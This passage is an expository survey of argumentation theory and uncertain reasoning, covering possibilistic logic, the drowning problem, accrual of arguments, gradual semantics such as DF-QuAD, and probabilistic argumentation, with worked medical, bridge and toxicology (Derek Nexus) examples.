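Elvang-Gøransson and colleagues also define grades that depend on the arguments for both *p* and not-*p*. For example, *p* is "problematic" if *p* and not-*p* are both plausible, and "equivocal" if both are supported. Taken literally, the second definition makes every sentence equivocal if the database contains a contradiction. They concede that some of their definitions don't match the ordinary meanings of the words, and describe the vocabulary as an "interesting experiment".

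### Priorities and the ulcer example

The five classes treat all statements as equally good. The same paper shows how priorities could help, using the example of a patient who sometimes has stomach pain immediately after meals and sometimes has delayed pain. The immediate pain is more dominant. The doctor associates immediate pain with gastric ulcer and delayed pain with duodenal ulcer, and thinks it unlikely that the patient has both.

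Without priorities, each diagnosis has consistent arguments for and against it, so all four conclusions are merely plausible. The doctor then ranks immediate pain above delayed pain, and both above the three general rules, which rank equally. One argument takes priority over another if one of its premises ranks above every premise of the other. A conclusion now counts as probable if its argument takes priority over every consistent argument against it.

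The argument for gastric ulcer includes the immediate pain. The argument against it includes the delayed pain, the rule linking that pain to duodenal ulcer, and the rule that the patient does not have both ulcers. Immediate pain outranks all three, so gastric ulcer becomes probable and duodenal ulcer does not.

This rule looks only at an argument's best premise. Suppose the doctor ranks the rules too, and the link from immediate pain to gastric ulcer turns out to be little more than a guess:

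| Statement | Rank |
|---|---|
| The patient has immediate pain | 0.9 |
| The patient has delayed pain | 0.8 |
| Delayed pain indicates duodenal ulcer | 0.7 |
| The patient does not have both ulcers | 0.7 |
| Immediate pain indicates gastric ulcer | 0.1 |

The best-premise rule still favours gastric ulcer, because 0.9 is higher than the value of any premise on the other side. Comparing worst premises favours the other side, with 0.7 against gastric ulcer and 0.1 for it. With the paper's original ranking, comparing worst premises gives a tie, since every argument uses at least one of the equally ranked rules.

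The best-premise rule makes some sense if the ranking records how prominent a symptom is and the rules are equally trustworthy. It is hard to defend as a way of comparing certainty, because an argument with one solid fact can rank high however many bad inferences it contains. The elitist comparison of Modgil and Prakken uses the weakest member instead. One set is weaker than another if it has a member that ranks below every member of the other.

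### Weighing an argument by its weakest premise

Possibilistic logic, which the Toulouse group developed, compares worst premises. Lang, Dubois and Prade (1991), in *A Logic of Graded Possibility and Certainty Coping with Partial Inconsistency*, write N(φ) for the degree to which φ is certain and Π(φ) for the degree to which it is possible. The two are related by

N(φ) = 1 − Π(¬φ)

N(φ ∧ ψ) = min(N(φ), N(ψ))

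The first equation defines a statement's certainty as the degree to which its negation is impossible. Someone who knows nothing about φ can give both φ and not-φ a certainty of 0, whereas their probabilities must add up to 1. The second equation makes a conjunction as certain as its least certain part. An argument's weight is therefore the certainty of its least certain premise, and a conclusion's weight is that of its strongest argument.

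In one example, an expert is fairly sure that some hostages will be freed (0.8), and another thinks that Peter will win an election if they are freed (0.6). A third suspects that Peter will be the victim of a scandal (0.3), which would almost certainly cost him the election (0.9). The argument that he will win has strength min(0.8, 0.6) = 0.6, and the argument that he will lose has strength min(0.3, 0.9) = 0.3. The stronger argument prevails, so the conclusion is that he will win, with certainty 0.6.

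Benferhat and colleagues turn this comparison into a general rule. A proposition φ holds with weight α if its strongest consistent argument weighs α and every consistent argument for not-φ weighs less. A program can apply the rule by starting with the most certain layer of information and checking whether any consistent part of it implies φ or not-φ. If only one follows, the program accepts it. If both follow, the program stops without a conclusion. If neither follows, it adds the next layer and checks again.

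Multiplying the weights is an alternative to taking the minimum. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) distinguishes the principle that an argument is exactly as strong as its weakest premise or inference rule from the principle that it is no stronger. Multiplication satisfies only the second. The paper considers the first very restrictive. A drawback of the first principle is that ten equally doubtful premises weaken an argument no more than one does.

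John Pollock defended the weakest-link view for degrees of justification, under which combined information is as well justified as its weakest part. An engineer designing a bridge may combine a hundred independent pieces of information, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all of them are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If justification fell in the same way, the engineer could not justifiably rely on all the information at once, and Pollock thought nobody could then build a bridge. Engineers do reason as the weakest-link view describes, but they also add safety margins, partly because errors accumulate.

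Lotteries are a harder case for the weakest-link principle. In Pollock's theory, a high probability that something is true is a defeasible reason to believe it, and a higher probability is a stronger reason. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, there is a reason of strength 0.999 to believe that ticket 1 will lose. But there are equally strong reasons to believe that each of the other 999 tickets will lose, and together they imply that ticket 1 will win. By the weakest-link principle, this argument is as strong as the first, although its conclusion has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

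Pollock's answer was collective defeat, meaning that none of the conclusions is justified because the arguments are equally strong. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (1995) discusses the objection that almost any inductive inference can be recast as a lottery, so collective defeat would block far more than beliefs about lottery tickets.

### Information lost by drowning

Standard possibilistic entailment is more cautious than comparing the strongest arguments. Divide the database into layers B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ, from most to least certain. A proposition φ follows with the weight of layer Bᵢ if:

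- B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bᵢ is consistent;
- B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bᵢ entails φ; and
- no smaller number of layers, counted from the top, entails φ.

In effect, the reasoner stops just before the first layer that would introduce a contradiction and discards everything from there down. Some of the discarded information may have nothing to do with the contradiction. Benferhat and colleagues call this the drowning problem and illustrate it with a penguin:

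1. Tweety is a penguin.
2. Penguins are birds. Penguins do not fly.
3. Birds fly. Birds have wings.

The first two layers are consistent and imply that Tweety is a bird that does not fly. The third layer contradicts this, so the reasoner discards all of it and can no longer conclude that Tweety has wings. By comparing the strongest arguments instead, the reasoner can conclude that Tweety has wings, because there is an argument for this and none against it. The reasoner still concludes that Tweety does not fly, because the argument that Tweety flies is weaker than the argument that it does not.

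One remedy within the layered approach is to restore the free statements. "Birds have wings" plays no part in the contradiction, so it is restored, but "birds fly" is not. Gerhard Brewka proposed a bolder remedy that uses preferred sub-bases. The reasoner keeps as much of the first layer as is consistent, then adds as much of the second as possible, and so on to the last. If this can produce more than one sub-base, a conclusion must follow from all of them. For Tweety, the only preferred sub-base contains everything except "birds fly".

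*Possibility and Necessity Functions over Non-classical Logics* (1994) agrees that selecting consistent subsets solves the drowning problem, but objects that the results no longer show where the contradictions are, so a disputed conclusion looks the same as an undisputed one.

A further refinement keeps only the sub-bases with the most statements in each layer. Suppose a single layer contains A, B, C, "not both A and B", "not both A and C" and "if A then D". Dropping A alone restores consistency, so this method keeps the other five statements and concludes not-A. However, the count depends on how the information is divided into statements. Benferhat and colleagues point out that rewriting a sub-base as more statements with the same overall meaning can change which sub-base is kept.

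### Conclusions that do not combine

A drawback of keeping all the arguments is that a reasoner who compares the strongest ones may accept φ and accept ψ without being able to accept "φ and ψ".

Suppose two equally reliable people tell a traveller about a bridge. The first says it is open, and the second says it is closed. If it is open, the bus will run, and if it is closed, the ferry will run. The first report supports an argument that the bus will run, and there is no argument that it will not, so the traveller accepts that it will. The traveller accepts that the ferry will run for the same reason, based on the second report. But no consistent argument shows that both will run, because it would need both reports, which contradict each other.

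Benferhat and colleagues do not consider this a major drawback, because someone may believe two compatible things for conflicting reasons. Still, the traveller in this example would wait at the bus stop because of a report that is as likely to be wrong as right. The five verbal grades have the same problem, since "the bridge is open" is plausible while "the bus will run" is probable.

With three conclusions, the result can be an outright contradiction. Benferhat and colleagues show this with abstract formulas, and three incompatible accounts of the bridge have the same effect:

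- The bridge is open. If so, the bus runs.
- The bridge is closed for repairs and there is no strike. If so, the ferry runs.
- The bridge is closed because of a strike. If so, the bus and the ferry do not both run.

If all the statements are equally reliable, the traveller accepts that the bus runs, that the ferry runs, and that they do not both run. Any two of these conclusions are compatible, but all three together are not. None of them has a counterargument, because an argument against one would have to combine accounts that exclude each other.

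The same paper suggests giving each statement two weights, one for the strongest argument in its favour and one for the strongest argument against it. Inference then carries the conflict forward. Suppose "*p* or *q*" has weights (α, β), and "not-*q* or *r*" has weights (γ, δ). The conclusion "*p* or *r*" then has

certainty = min(max(γ, β), max(α, δ))

conflict = max(β, δ)

In the example with the bus and the ferry, suppose both reports have weight 0.5 and the rule that the bus runs if the bridge is open has weight 0.8, with nothing against it. "The bridge is open" has weights (0.5, 0.5). "The bus will run" then has certainty min(max(0.8, 0.5), max(0.5, 0)) = 0.5 and conflict max(0.5, 0) = 0.5. The conflict cancels the certainty, so the traveller learns nothing about the bus, which seems right.

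### The verdicts on the bridge

The bridge case can be written as a layered database:

| Certainty | Statements |
|---|---|
| 1 | If the bulletin is right, the bridge is open. If the driver's report concerns this bridge, the bridge is closed. If the driver was at another crossing, the report does not concern this bridge. |
| 0.8 | The driver was at another crossing. |
| 0.7 | The driver's report concerns this bridge. |
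| 0.6 | The bulletin is right. |

The methods disagree about what follows.

| Method | Verdict | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Five acceptability classes | tie | "Open" and "closed" each have a consistent argument, so both are plausible. |
| Standard possibilistic entailment | silent | The 0.7 layer contradicts the layers above it, so the reasoner discards it together with the 0.6 layer. |
| The same, with free statements restored | silent | The bulletin conflicts with the driver's report, so it is not free. |
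| Two weights per statement | silent | The evidence against the driver's premise (0.8) outweighs it, and so does the evidence against the bulletin (0.7). |
| Strongest argument on each side | closed, 0.7 | The driver's argument weighs 0.7 and the bulletin's 0.6. |
| Preferred sub-bases | open | The reasoner keeps the 0.8 layer, skips the 0.7 layer as inconsistent with it, and then adds the 0.6 layer. |
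| Dung's defence | open | C defeats B, which is the only argument that defeats A. |

The priority rule from the ulcer example would break the tie in the first row if only the three doubtful premises were ranked and everything else were background. The driver's premise would then outrank every premise of the bulletin's argument, so "closed" would become probable. If the certain statements were ranked at the top instead of treated as background, each argument would contain one of them and the tie would remain.

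The methods disagree mainly because not all of them look beyond the first counterargument. Comparing the strongest arguments about the bridge leaves out C, the stronger argument against the driver's premise. Preferred sub-bases and Dung's defence reject that premise before they reach the bulletin. Standard entailment rejects the premise too, but discards the bulletin along with it.

"Closed" is the hardest of these verdicts to defend. By the same method, the traveller would also accept that the driver's report does not concern this bridge, since the argument for that weighs 0.8 and the argument against it weighs 0.7. The traveller would then believe that the bridge is closed while rejecting the only reason to think so. This is another failure of conjunction, because no consistent argument supports both conclusions.

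Benferhat and colleagues considered a similar case and preferred their own method. In their example, A is more certain than not-A, and both are more certain than the rules "if A then not-D" and "if not-A then D". The arguments for D and not-D are equally strong, since each is only as strong as its rule, so comparing them doesn't settle whether D holds. The only preferred sub-base keeps A and drops not-A, so it implies not-D. They object that this destroys the argument for D. But that argument relies on not-A, which the more certain A contradicts, and this is a good reason to set it aside when deciding what to believe. Keeping it is more useful when the purpose is to record what each source would imply.

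The London group partly addressed this problem. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues call an argument defeated if there is an undefeated argument against its conclusion or against something it depends on. For the chain of C, B and A, this definition gives the same result as Dung's: C is undefeated, so B is defeated and A is not. However, the definition is circular when two arguments attack each other. Each is then defeated if the other is not, and nothing determines which. Dung's extensions handle this case.

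Preferred sub-bases and Dung's defence can also give different results, because the result of Dung's defence depends on how one compares the arguments. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) cites a proof that the elitist weakest-link comparison cannot reproduce a "greedy" procedure, which applies the strongest available rules first. The proposed correction ignores the rules that two arguments share, so a weak rule in both no longer affects the comparison.

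### Graded words in medicine

The London group built these methods for doctors. Fox and colleagues say the basic ideas had been in practical use for some time, and cite the Oxford System of Medicine. Elvang-Gøransson and colleagues expected verbal grades to be most useful where reliable numbers are hard to get. They cite two earlier studies as evidence that qualitative reasoning performs well, but give no figures from them.

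A proposition's grade is not enough to decide what to do, since a dangerous disease may be worth testing for even if the argument that the patient has it is weak. Amgoud (2005), in *A unified setting for inference and decision*, therefore gives an argument for a decision two values, the certainty of its least certain belief and the importance of the goal at stake. The smaller value determines the argument's strength. On a scale from 0 to 5, an argument with certainty 3 and importance 2 is stronger than one with certainty 1 and importance 5. Amgoud calls this equal weighting open to discussion, since someone may care more about certainty. A doctor who suspects a rare but fatal disease may care more about importance.

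### Graded words in toxicology

The approach was used for longer in predicting whether chemicals are toxic. Krause, Fox and Judson (1995) explain in *Is There a Role for Qualitative Risk Assessment?* why numerical estimates were unattractive there. Researchers had tested only about 7,000 of the more than five million known chemicals to see whether they cause cancer. Animal tests use high doses, and different ways of extrapolating the same results to low doses gave risk estimates that varied by many orders of magnitude. A British government committee had declined to support routine numerical risk assessment for such chemicals.

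Their prototype, StAR, searched a chemical's structure for fragments associated with cancer, then assembled arguments for and against the hazard and summarised them in a word. One demonstration considered guinea pigs exposed to aniline. StAR found a suspicious fragment and predicted that aniline would easily enter fatty tissue, which counted in favour of a hazard. It also found that the animals were unlikely to convert aniline into a substance that causes cancer directly, which counted against. The summary was "equivocal", but it changed to "improbable" when the value for solubility in fat was lower.

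Krause and colleagues distinguish this approach from systems in which a defeated conclusion disappears. StAR showed the user both sides even when the evidence was strongly against a risk, and left the decision to the user. This is the best defence of grading that stops at the first counterargument. A toxicologist deciding which chemicals to investigate next needs to see a disputed hazard, even if one side has the stronger case. The same report would be less helpful to the traveller, who has to choose a road.

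They also planned experiments to find out whether people would understand the words as defined. *Risk Agoras* (McBurney and Parsons, 2000) describes a later system for arguing about chemicals and cancer. This system represents the conflict as a debate between opposing cases.

StAR borrowed its method of finding hazards from Derek, a program that contains rules written by toxicologists. Parsons and McBurney (2003), in *The use of expert systems for toxicology risk prediction*, report that Schering Agrochemicals created an early version of Derek and donated it to LHASA UK, a non-profit company based at the University of Leeds. StAR later influenced Derek in turn. Judson, Marchant and Vessey (2003), in *Using Argumentation for Absolute Reasoning about the Potential Toxicity of Chemicals*, applied a model of argumentation to Derek, including undercutting and chains of arguments.

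The current version, Derek Nexus, reports nine levels, which *Biotransformation of common NSAIDs by Cunninghamella species and resulting metabolite toxicity* lists as certain, probable, plausible, equivocal, doubted, improbable, impossible, contradicted and open. All except "contradicted" appear in the London group's papers of 1993 and 1995, but the meanings have changed. In 1993, a proposition was plausible if there was a consistent argument for it, even if there was an equally good one against it. In Derek Nexus, "plausible" means that "the weight of evidence supports the proposition", according to *In Silico Identification of Multi-Target Ligands as Promising Hit Compounds*.

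Users also disagree about the lowest level that counts as an alert. *Prioritisation of co-formulants and plant protection products for non-dietary risk assessment* includes "equivocal", while *Prioritization of Mycotoxins Based on Their Genotoxic Potential* starts at "plausible" and puts "equivocal" in a separate group. The scale is supposed to be non-numeric, but *Evaluation of Pyrrole Heterocyclic Derivatives as Selective MAO-B Inhibitors and Neuroprotectors* attaches percentages to it, with "probable" meaning at least 70% and "plausible" 30% to 69%. These differences show that the worry in 1995 that people would misread the words was justified.

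These choices matter because regulators use the predictions. *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* (Honma, 2020) describes ICH M7, a 2014 international guideline on impurities in medicines. The guideline lets manufacturers replace the Ames test, which detects mutations in bacteria, with two prediction programs, one based on rules and one on statistics. If neither program finds a suspicious structure, no further testing is necessary, so the lack of an argument that an impurity is mutagenic can be enough to accept it as non-mutagenic.

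### How well the predictions perform

Derek's record on the Ames test is mixed. *Development of a new quantitative structure–activity relationship model for predicting Ames mutagenicity* reports results from 2012 for an earlier version, Derek for Windows, on 367 food flavour chemicals. The program detected 38.9% of the chemicals that cause mutations and correctly cleared 93.4% of the others, and its overall accuracy was 88.0%. These percentages imply that 36 of the chemicals caused mutations and that the program missed 22 of them. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because labelling every chemical non-mutagenic would have given 90.2%.

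*The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* reports Derek Nexus's predictions for 17 compounds before expert review. Eight were right and nine were wrong. The sample is too small for a general estimate, but it shows why the guideline provides for expert judgement when predictions conflict.

Larger comparisons are more favourable to Derek Nexus. Between 2014 and 2017, a Japanese institute invited developers to predict unpublished Ames results for 12,140 chemicals. According to Honma, the 17 participating programs, including Derek Nexus, detected on average 57% to 58% of the harmful chemicals in each of the three rounds. In *Progress in Predicting Ames Test Outcomes from Chemical Structures*, Uesawa (2024) re-ranked 109 models from this challenge and a second one, adjusting for some models having skipped difficult chemicals. A version of Derek Nexus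 came sixth, and combinations of machine-learning models from Meiji Pharmaceutical University took the top four places.

Machine learning has since improved on this. *AmesNet* reports that a deep-learning model detected 72% of the harmful chemicals on a benchmark of unfamiliar structures, compared with an average of 46% for challenge participants. The two figures come from different tests, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Derek still has the advantage of showing which structure and rule led to a warning, so a toxicologist can dispute them.

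All these figures measure yes-or-no predictions, and they depend on the chemical rules at least as much as on how Derek combines arguments. They do not show whether the grades are informative. Testing that would require comparing the share of harmful chemicals among those graded "probable" with the share among those graded "plausible".

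## Combining several arguments into a score or a probability

Suppose a doctor has two arguments that an elderly patient has cancer. They rest on different symptoms, and their strengths are 0.7 and 0.5. If only the strongest argument counts, as with possibilistic weights, the conclusion has a strength of 0.7, and the second symptom makes no difference. Fox and colleagues instead combine the arguments with a rule that Jacob Bernoulli published in 1713:

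0.7 + 0.5 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.85

When two arguments support a conclusion, it loses their support only if both fail. If they fail independently, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, both fail with probability 0.15, so their combined strength is 0.85. For independent arguments with strengths a₁, …, aₙ, the combined strength is 1 − (1 − a₁) × … × (1 − aₙ).

Fox and colleagues chose the two figures arbitrarily and assumed that the symptoms were independent. They offer Bernoulli's rule as one option among several. A program without numbers can count the arguments for a conclusion, unless one of them is conclusive. Neither method includes the arguments against the conclusion, so a program has to combine those separately and compare the two results.

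### Do arguments add up?

This strengthening of a conclusion by additional arguments is called accrual. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, denies that it applies to beliefs, although most people find accrual obvious.

Suppose that Brown and Smith both say the president of Fredonia has been assassinated. For Pollock, the reliability of their two reports together depends on how often a claim is true when two people in their community make it. Two reports are more reliable than one if people there speak independently, but less reliable if they tend to confirm each other's statements only when they are lying. A single report can be equally reliable in both kinds of community, so its reliability can't determine the reliability of two. According to Pollock, the pair of reports supplies a third argument with its own strength, and a conclusion is as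 strong as the best argument for it.

*Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*, by Pollock, gives a harder case. Herman has symptoms that make it 60% likely that he is lactose intolerant. For someone with these symptoms, a positive result on one test raises the probability from 60% to 70%, and a positive result on another raises it from 60% to 75%. Herman tests positive on both, but nobody has studied people with both results. Pollock grants that we would expect the probability to be higher than 75%, but still counts only the best argument. One practical reason is that adding arguments together requires recognising when two of them are the same argument in different words, and there is no quick general test for this.

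Bernoulli's rule puts the probability that Herman has the condition at 0.7 + 0.75 − 0.525 = 0.925. This is too high because the rule counts the symptoms twice, once in each figure. A better calculation starts with the odds given by the symptoms, 1.5 to 1, then multiplies them by 14/9 for one test and by 2 for the other. If the tests err independently, both among people who have the condition and among people who don't, the final odds are 14 to 3, or about 82%. Without that assumption, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Both 82% and Pollock's 75% are therefore guesses, but 82% is the better one unless there is reason to think the tests make the same mistakes.

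Verheij (1999), in *Accrual of arguments in defeasible argumentation*, defends accrual with a legal example. A judge would not punish John for robbing someone, because he is a first offender, and would not punish him if he had only injured someone, but may punish him if he has done both. Verheij sees Pollock's community of liars as an exception to the rule that arguments normally reinforce each other, and represents it by adding a statement that the two testimonies defeat each other.

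The example does not settle the dispute, because it concerns what to do rather than what to believe, and Pollock accepts that two reasons for an action normally make a stronger case than one. On beliefs, the two sides differ mainly about what to presume when nobody knows how the arguments interact.

Prakken, in *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning*, sets out three principles that any treatment of accrual should satisfy:

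- A combination of arguments can be weaker than its members. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go jogging, but some runners enjoy the two together.
- When a combination applies, its members no longer count separately. If the runner has a good enough reason to go out in hot rain, the rain alone cannot then defeat that reason.
- Flawed arguments do not contribute. A witness who turns out to be unreliable drops out before anyone weighs the rest.

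Bernoulli's rule and the rule of counting only the strongest argument both violate the first principle, since their results are never lower than the strength of the strongest argument. Prakken concludes that in general one cannot calculate the strength of a combination from the strengths of its members.

A more recent model by Prakken, in *Argument Accrual, ASPIC+ and Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, therefore requires the user to rank sets of arguments. Two arguments for a conclusion can each rank below an argument against it, while the pair ranks above it. The model removes undercut arguments from a set before comparing it with others. This meets all three principles, but ten arguments for one conclusion form 1,023 non-empty sets, and the user has to rank the relevant ones. *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018) avoids the ranking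 by counting arguments, and shows that this simple form of accrual fits within Dung's theory.

### When arguments share evidence

Suppose that both of the doctor's arguments depend on the patient's notes, which have a probability of 0.8 of being correct. The remaining steps then have probabilities of 0.875 and 0.625, since 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7 and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. At least one argument holds if the notes are correct and the remaining steps do not both fail:

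0.8 × (1 − 0.125 × 0.375) ≈ 0.76

Both arguments fail if the notes are wrong, yet Bernoulli's rule still gives 0.85, which is higher than the probability that the notes are correct. In the extreme case, where the same argument is repeated, entering the argument of strength 0.7 twice gives 0.91, and ten times gives more than 0.9999.

*Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (Tammet 2026) describes a program, GK, that avoids this error. GK records which uncertain premises each proof uses, then calculates the probability that at least one proof is available, counting shared premises only once. It can detect sharing only if the database reveals it, so if a user enters the same statement twice, GK treats the entries as separate sources. Two newspapers that copied one press release will likewise look independent unless someone records where their stories came from.

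### Three formulas for scoring an argument

Attacks raise the question of accrual too, because several weak counterarguments might together do as much damage as a strong one. A gradual semantics answers it with a formula. Each argument *a* starts with a base strength w(a) between 0 and 1, and the formula turns this into a final score s(a) that depends on the scores of its attackers b₁, …, bₙ. For graphs that contain only attacks, three common formulas are:

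- Weighted h-categoriser: s(a) = w(a) / (1 + s(b₁) + … + s(bₙ))
- DF-QuAD: s(a) = w(a) × (1 − s(b₁)) × … × (1 − s(bₙ))
- Quadratic energy: s(a) = w(a) / (1 + E²), where E = s(b₁) + … + s(bₙ)

*Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks* (Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues) compares existing semantics against a list of general principles, then introduces the weighted h-categoriser. *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues) introduces DF-QuAD to help people who map out the arguments about a difficult decision.

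In the bridge chain, nothing attacks C, so it keeps its base strength of 0.8. The scores of B and then A follow:

| Semantics | Score of B | Score of A |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted h-categoriser | 0.7 / 1.8 ≈ 0.389 | 0.6 / 1.389 ≈ 0.432 |
| DF-QuAD | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.140 | 0.6 × 0.86 = 0.516 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.7 / 1.64 ≈ 0.427 | 0.6 / 1.182 ≈ 0.508 |

Without C, A would score 0.353, 0.180 and 0.403 respectively. C's defence raises A's score under every formula, but never back to 0.6, whereas under Dung's semantics a defended argument recovers completely.

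DF-QuAD and quadratic energy also allow for supporting arguments. As Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, explain, each calculation has two steps. The first combines the attackers and supporters into one number, g:

DF-QuAD: g = ∏(1 − s(attacker)) − ∏(1 − s(supporter))

Quadratic energy: g = ∑ s(supporter) − ∑ s(attacker)

Here ∏ multiplies over all the attackers or supporters, and an empty product equals 1. The second step moves the base strength down if g is negative and up if it is positive:

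s(a) = w(a) − w(a) × h(−g) + (1 − w(a)) × h(g)

For DF-QuAD, h(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. For quadratic energy, h(x) is x² / (1 + x²) if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a claim has a base strength of 0 and two supporters with scores of 0.7 and 0.5. DF-QuAD combines the supporters by Bernoulli's rule and gives the claim 0.85. The quadratic energy model gives it 1.44 / 2.44 ≈ 0.59, which is less than the stronger supporter's score.

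In a graph without cycles, a program can calculate the scores by working forward from the unattacked arguments, in time proportional to the size of the graph. With cycles, it starts from the base strengths and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. Yin and colleagues warn that for semantics with support the scores sometimes never settle, although a continuous version of the calculation has settled in every known case. *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics* (2022) excludes DF-QuAD because its designers intended it only for graphs without cycles.

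Another problem with the bridge chain is that it uses the strengths twice, first to remove the failed attacks and then as base strengths. Restoring B′ and keeping all five attacks avoids this. Solving the equations for that graph gives A a score of about 0.444 with the weighted h-categoriser, 0.506 with DF-QuAD and 0.554 with quadratic energy.

### What a score means

Some systems turn the score into a verdict. One method in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) outputs "true" if the claim scores at least 0.5. In both the chain and the full graph, the bulletin's argument reaches this threshold under DF-QuAD and quadratic energy but not under the weighted h-categoriser.

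Scoring formulas can give different results for the same evidence because they use different scales, and a score of 0.5 has no common meaning across them. For example, an argument with a base strength of 0.6 stays at 0.5 or above if its only attacker scores at most 0.2 under the weighted h-categoriser, 0.17 under DF-QuAD or 0.45 under quadratic energy.

Even within one semantics, which argument scores higher can depend on the exact base strengths and not just on their order. All three formulas put A above B in the chain, but with base strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which keep the same order, all three put B above A. DF-QuAD, for example, gives A 0.086 and B 0.140. Anyone who uses a gradual semantics therefore has to explain where the base strengths came from and justify the gaps between them, such as the gap between 0.6 and 0.7. Yin and colleagues suggest taking base strengths from film reviews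 in a recommendation system, while Han and colleagues use a language model's assessment of each argument.

The formulas also disagree about whether weak attacks add up. The max-based semantics, which *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (2025) describes as favouring the quality of attackers over their number, counts only the strongest attacker:

s(a) = w(a) / (1 + the highest score among the attackers)

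In the bridge chain, it gives the same result as the weighted h-categoriser, because no argument has more than one attacker. The difference appears when an argument with a base strength of 0.6 faces either one attacker with a score of 0.8 or four with a score of 0.3 each:

| Semantics | One attacker at 0.8 | Four attackers at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Max-based | 0.333 | 0.462 |
| DF-QuAD | 0.120 | 0.144 |
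| Weighted h-categoriser | 0.333 | 0.273 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.366 | 0.246 |

The four weak attackers lower the target's score more than the strong one does under the last two formulas, and less under the first two. The max-based semantics suits four attackers that repeat one rumour, while the other formulas may suit four separate sources. The graph does not show which case applies, so a modeller has to find out before choosing a formula.

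### The probability that an argument is present

Probability theory gives such numbers a clearer meaning. In the constellations approach, it is uncertain which arguments belong in the graph. Each possible selection of arguments gives a subgraph, and the probability that an argument is accepted is the sum of the probabilities of the subgraphs in which it is accepted under Dung's semantics.

The bridge figures need a new interpretation here, because the premises of B and C cannot both be true. Suppose the traveller receives the three pieces of news over a bad telephone line, and they get through with probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, independently of one another. Each piece of news that arrives gives the traveller the corresponding argument. B and C can then both be present, although their premises conflict. A is present in four of the eight possible graphs:

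| Arguments present | Probability | Is A accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 | yes, C defends it |
| A, B | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.084 | no |
| A, C | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.144 | yes |
| A | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036 | yes |

The total for acceptance is 0.516. There is a shorter way to get it. A succeeds if it is present and it is not the case that B arrives without C, which gives:

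0.6 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.516

This is exactly the DF-QuAD score, and the match is no accident. Take any finite graph of attacks that forms a tree, with the argument of interest at the root and every other argument attacking exactly one argument. A reasoner accepts an argument if it is present and the reasoner accepts none of its attackers. Whether an attacker succeeds depends only on that attacker and the arguments behind it, and in a tree, different attackers have no arguments behind them in common. If the arguments are present independently, the successes of the attackers are therefore independent too, so:

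P(a succeeds) = w(a) × (1 − P(b₁ succeeds)) × … × (1 − P(bₙ succeeds))

This is DF-QuAD's formula. Both methods also give an unattacked argument its base strength, so they agree at every step up to the root.

The DF-QuAD score and the probability can differ when two branches share an argument. Suppose that B₁ and B₂ both attack A, and D attacks both of them. D is present with probability 0.5, and the others are certain to be present. A succeeds exactly when D is present, so its probability is 0.5. DF-QuAD gives B₁ and B₂ scores of 0.5 each, then multiplies as though they were independent, which gives A only 0.25. This is the same error as in the example of the patient's notes, but here it makes the conclusion look weaker than it is.

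The result of 0.516 is the probability that the traveller ends up with a successful argument that the bridge is open, not the probability that it is open. The driver's argument succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and neither succeeds with the remaining probability of 0.344.

### Probability as degree of belief

In the epistemic approach, the graph is fixed and the probability of an argument is how strongly someone believes that its premises and reasoning are good. Hunter and Thimm (2014), in *Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information*, count an argument as believed if its probability is above 0.5 and disbelieved if it is below 0.5. They have in mind someone who watches a debate on television and cannot answer back. Such a person may disbelieve an argument that nobody has attacked.

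Nothing so far prevents a viewer from firmly believing two arguments that attack each other. Hunter and Thimm therefore study conditions on the probabilities, including these:

- Coherence: if X attacks Y, then P(X) + P(Y) ≤ 1.
- Foundation: an unattacked argument has probability 1.
- Semi-optimism: an attacked argument has a probability of at least 1 minus the sum of its attackers' probabilities.

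The bridge figures violate coherence, since the probabilities of A and B add up to 1.3 and those of B and C to 1.5. A traveller who keeps C at 0.8 must lower B to 0.2 or less. Coherence then allows any probability for A up to 1 − P(B). If semi-optimism also holds, B must be exactly 0.2 and A exactly 0.8. Adding foundation raises C to 1, which makes B 0 and A 1 and so matches the grounded extension.

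That agreement is part of a general result. Among the probabilities that satisfy coherence, foundation and semi-optimism, those with maximum entropy, which commit the reasoner to least, match the grounded labelling in every finite graph. Hunter and Thimm also state that coherence, foundation and the restriction to the values 0, 0.5 and 1 guarantee a complete labelling. The bridge chain is a counterexample. Setting C to 1 and both B and A to 0 meets all three conditions, but a complete labelling would have to accept A, because its only attacker, B, is out.

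Unlike the constellations approach, this approach does not assume independence. However, its conditions often permit a range of beliefs, and the graph gives no reason to hold one rather than another.

### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian might object that these formulas are unnecessary, since probability theory already has a general method for handling conflicting evidence: calculate how probable a conclusion is given everything one knows. Pollock's later paper gives an example with two weather forecasters. Jones, who is right 90% of the time, predicts rain. Smith, who goes by the pain in a bunion and is right 80% of the time, predicts dry weather. Pollock argues that Smith's prediction should weaken our belief in rain without cancelling it, and should weaken it much more if Smith is right 89% of the time.

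Probability theory gives this result without a special rule for counterarguments. If rain and dry weather were equally likely beforehand and the forecasters err independently, the probability of rain is 69% in the first case and 53% in the second.

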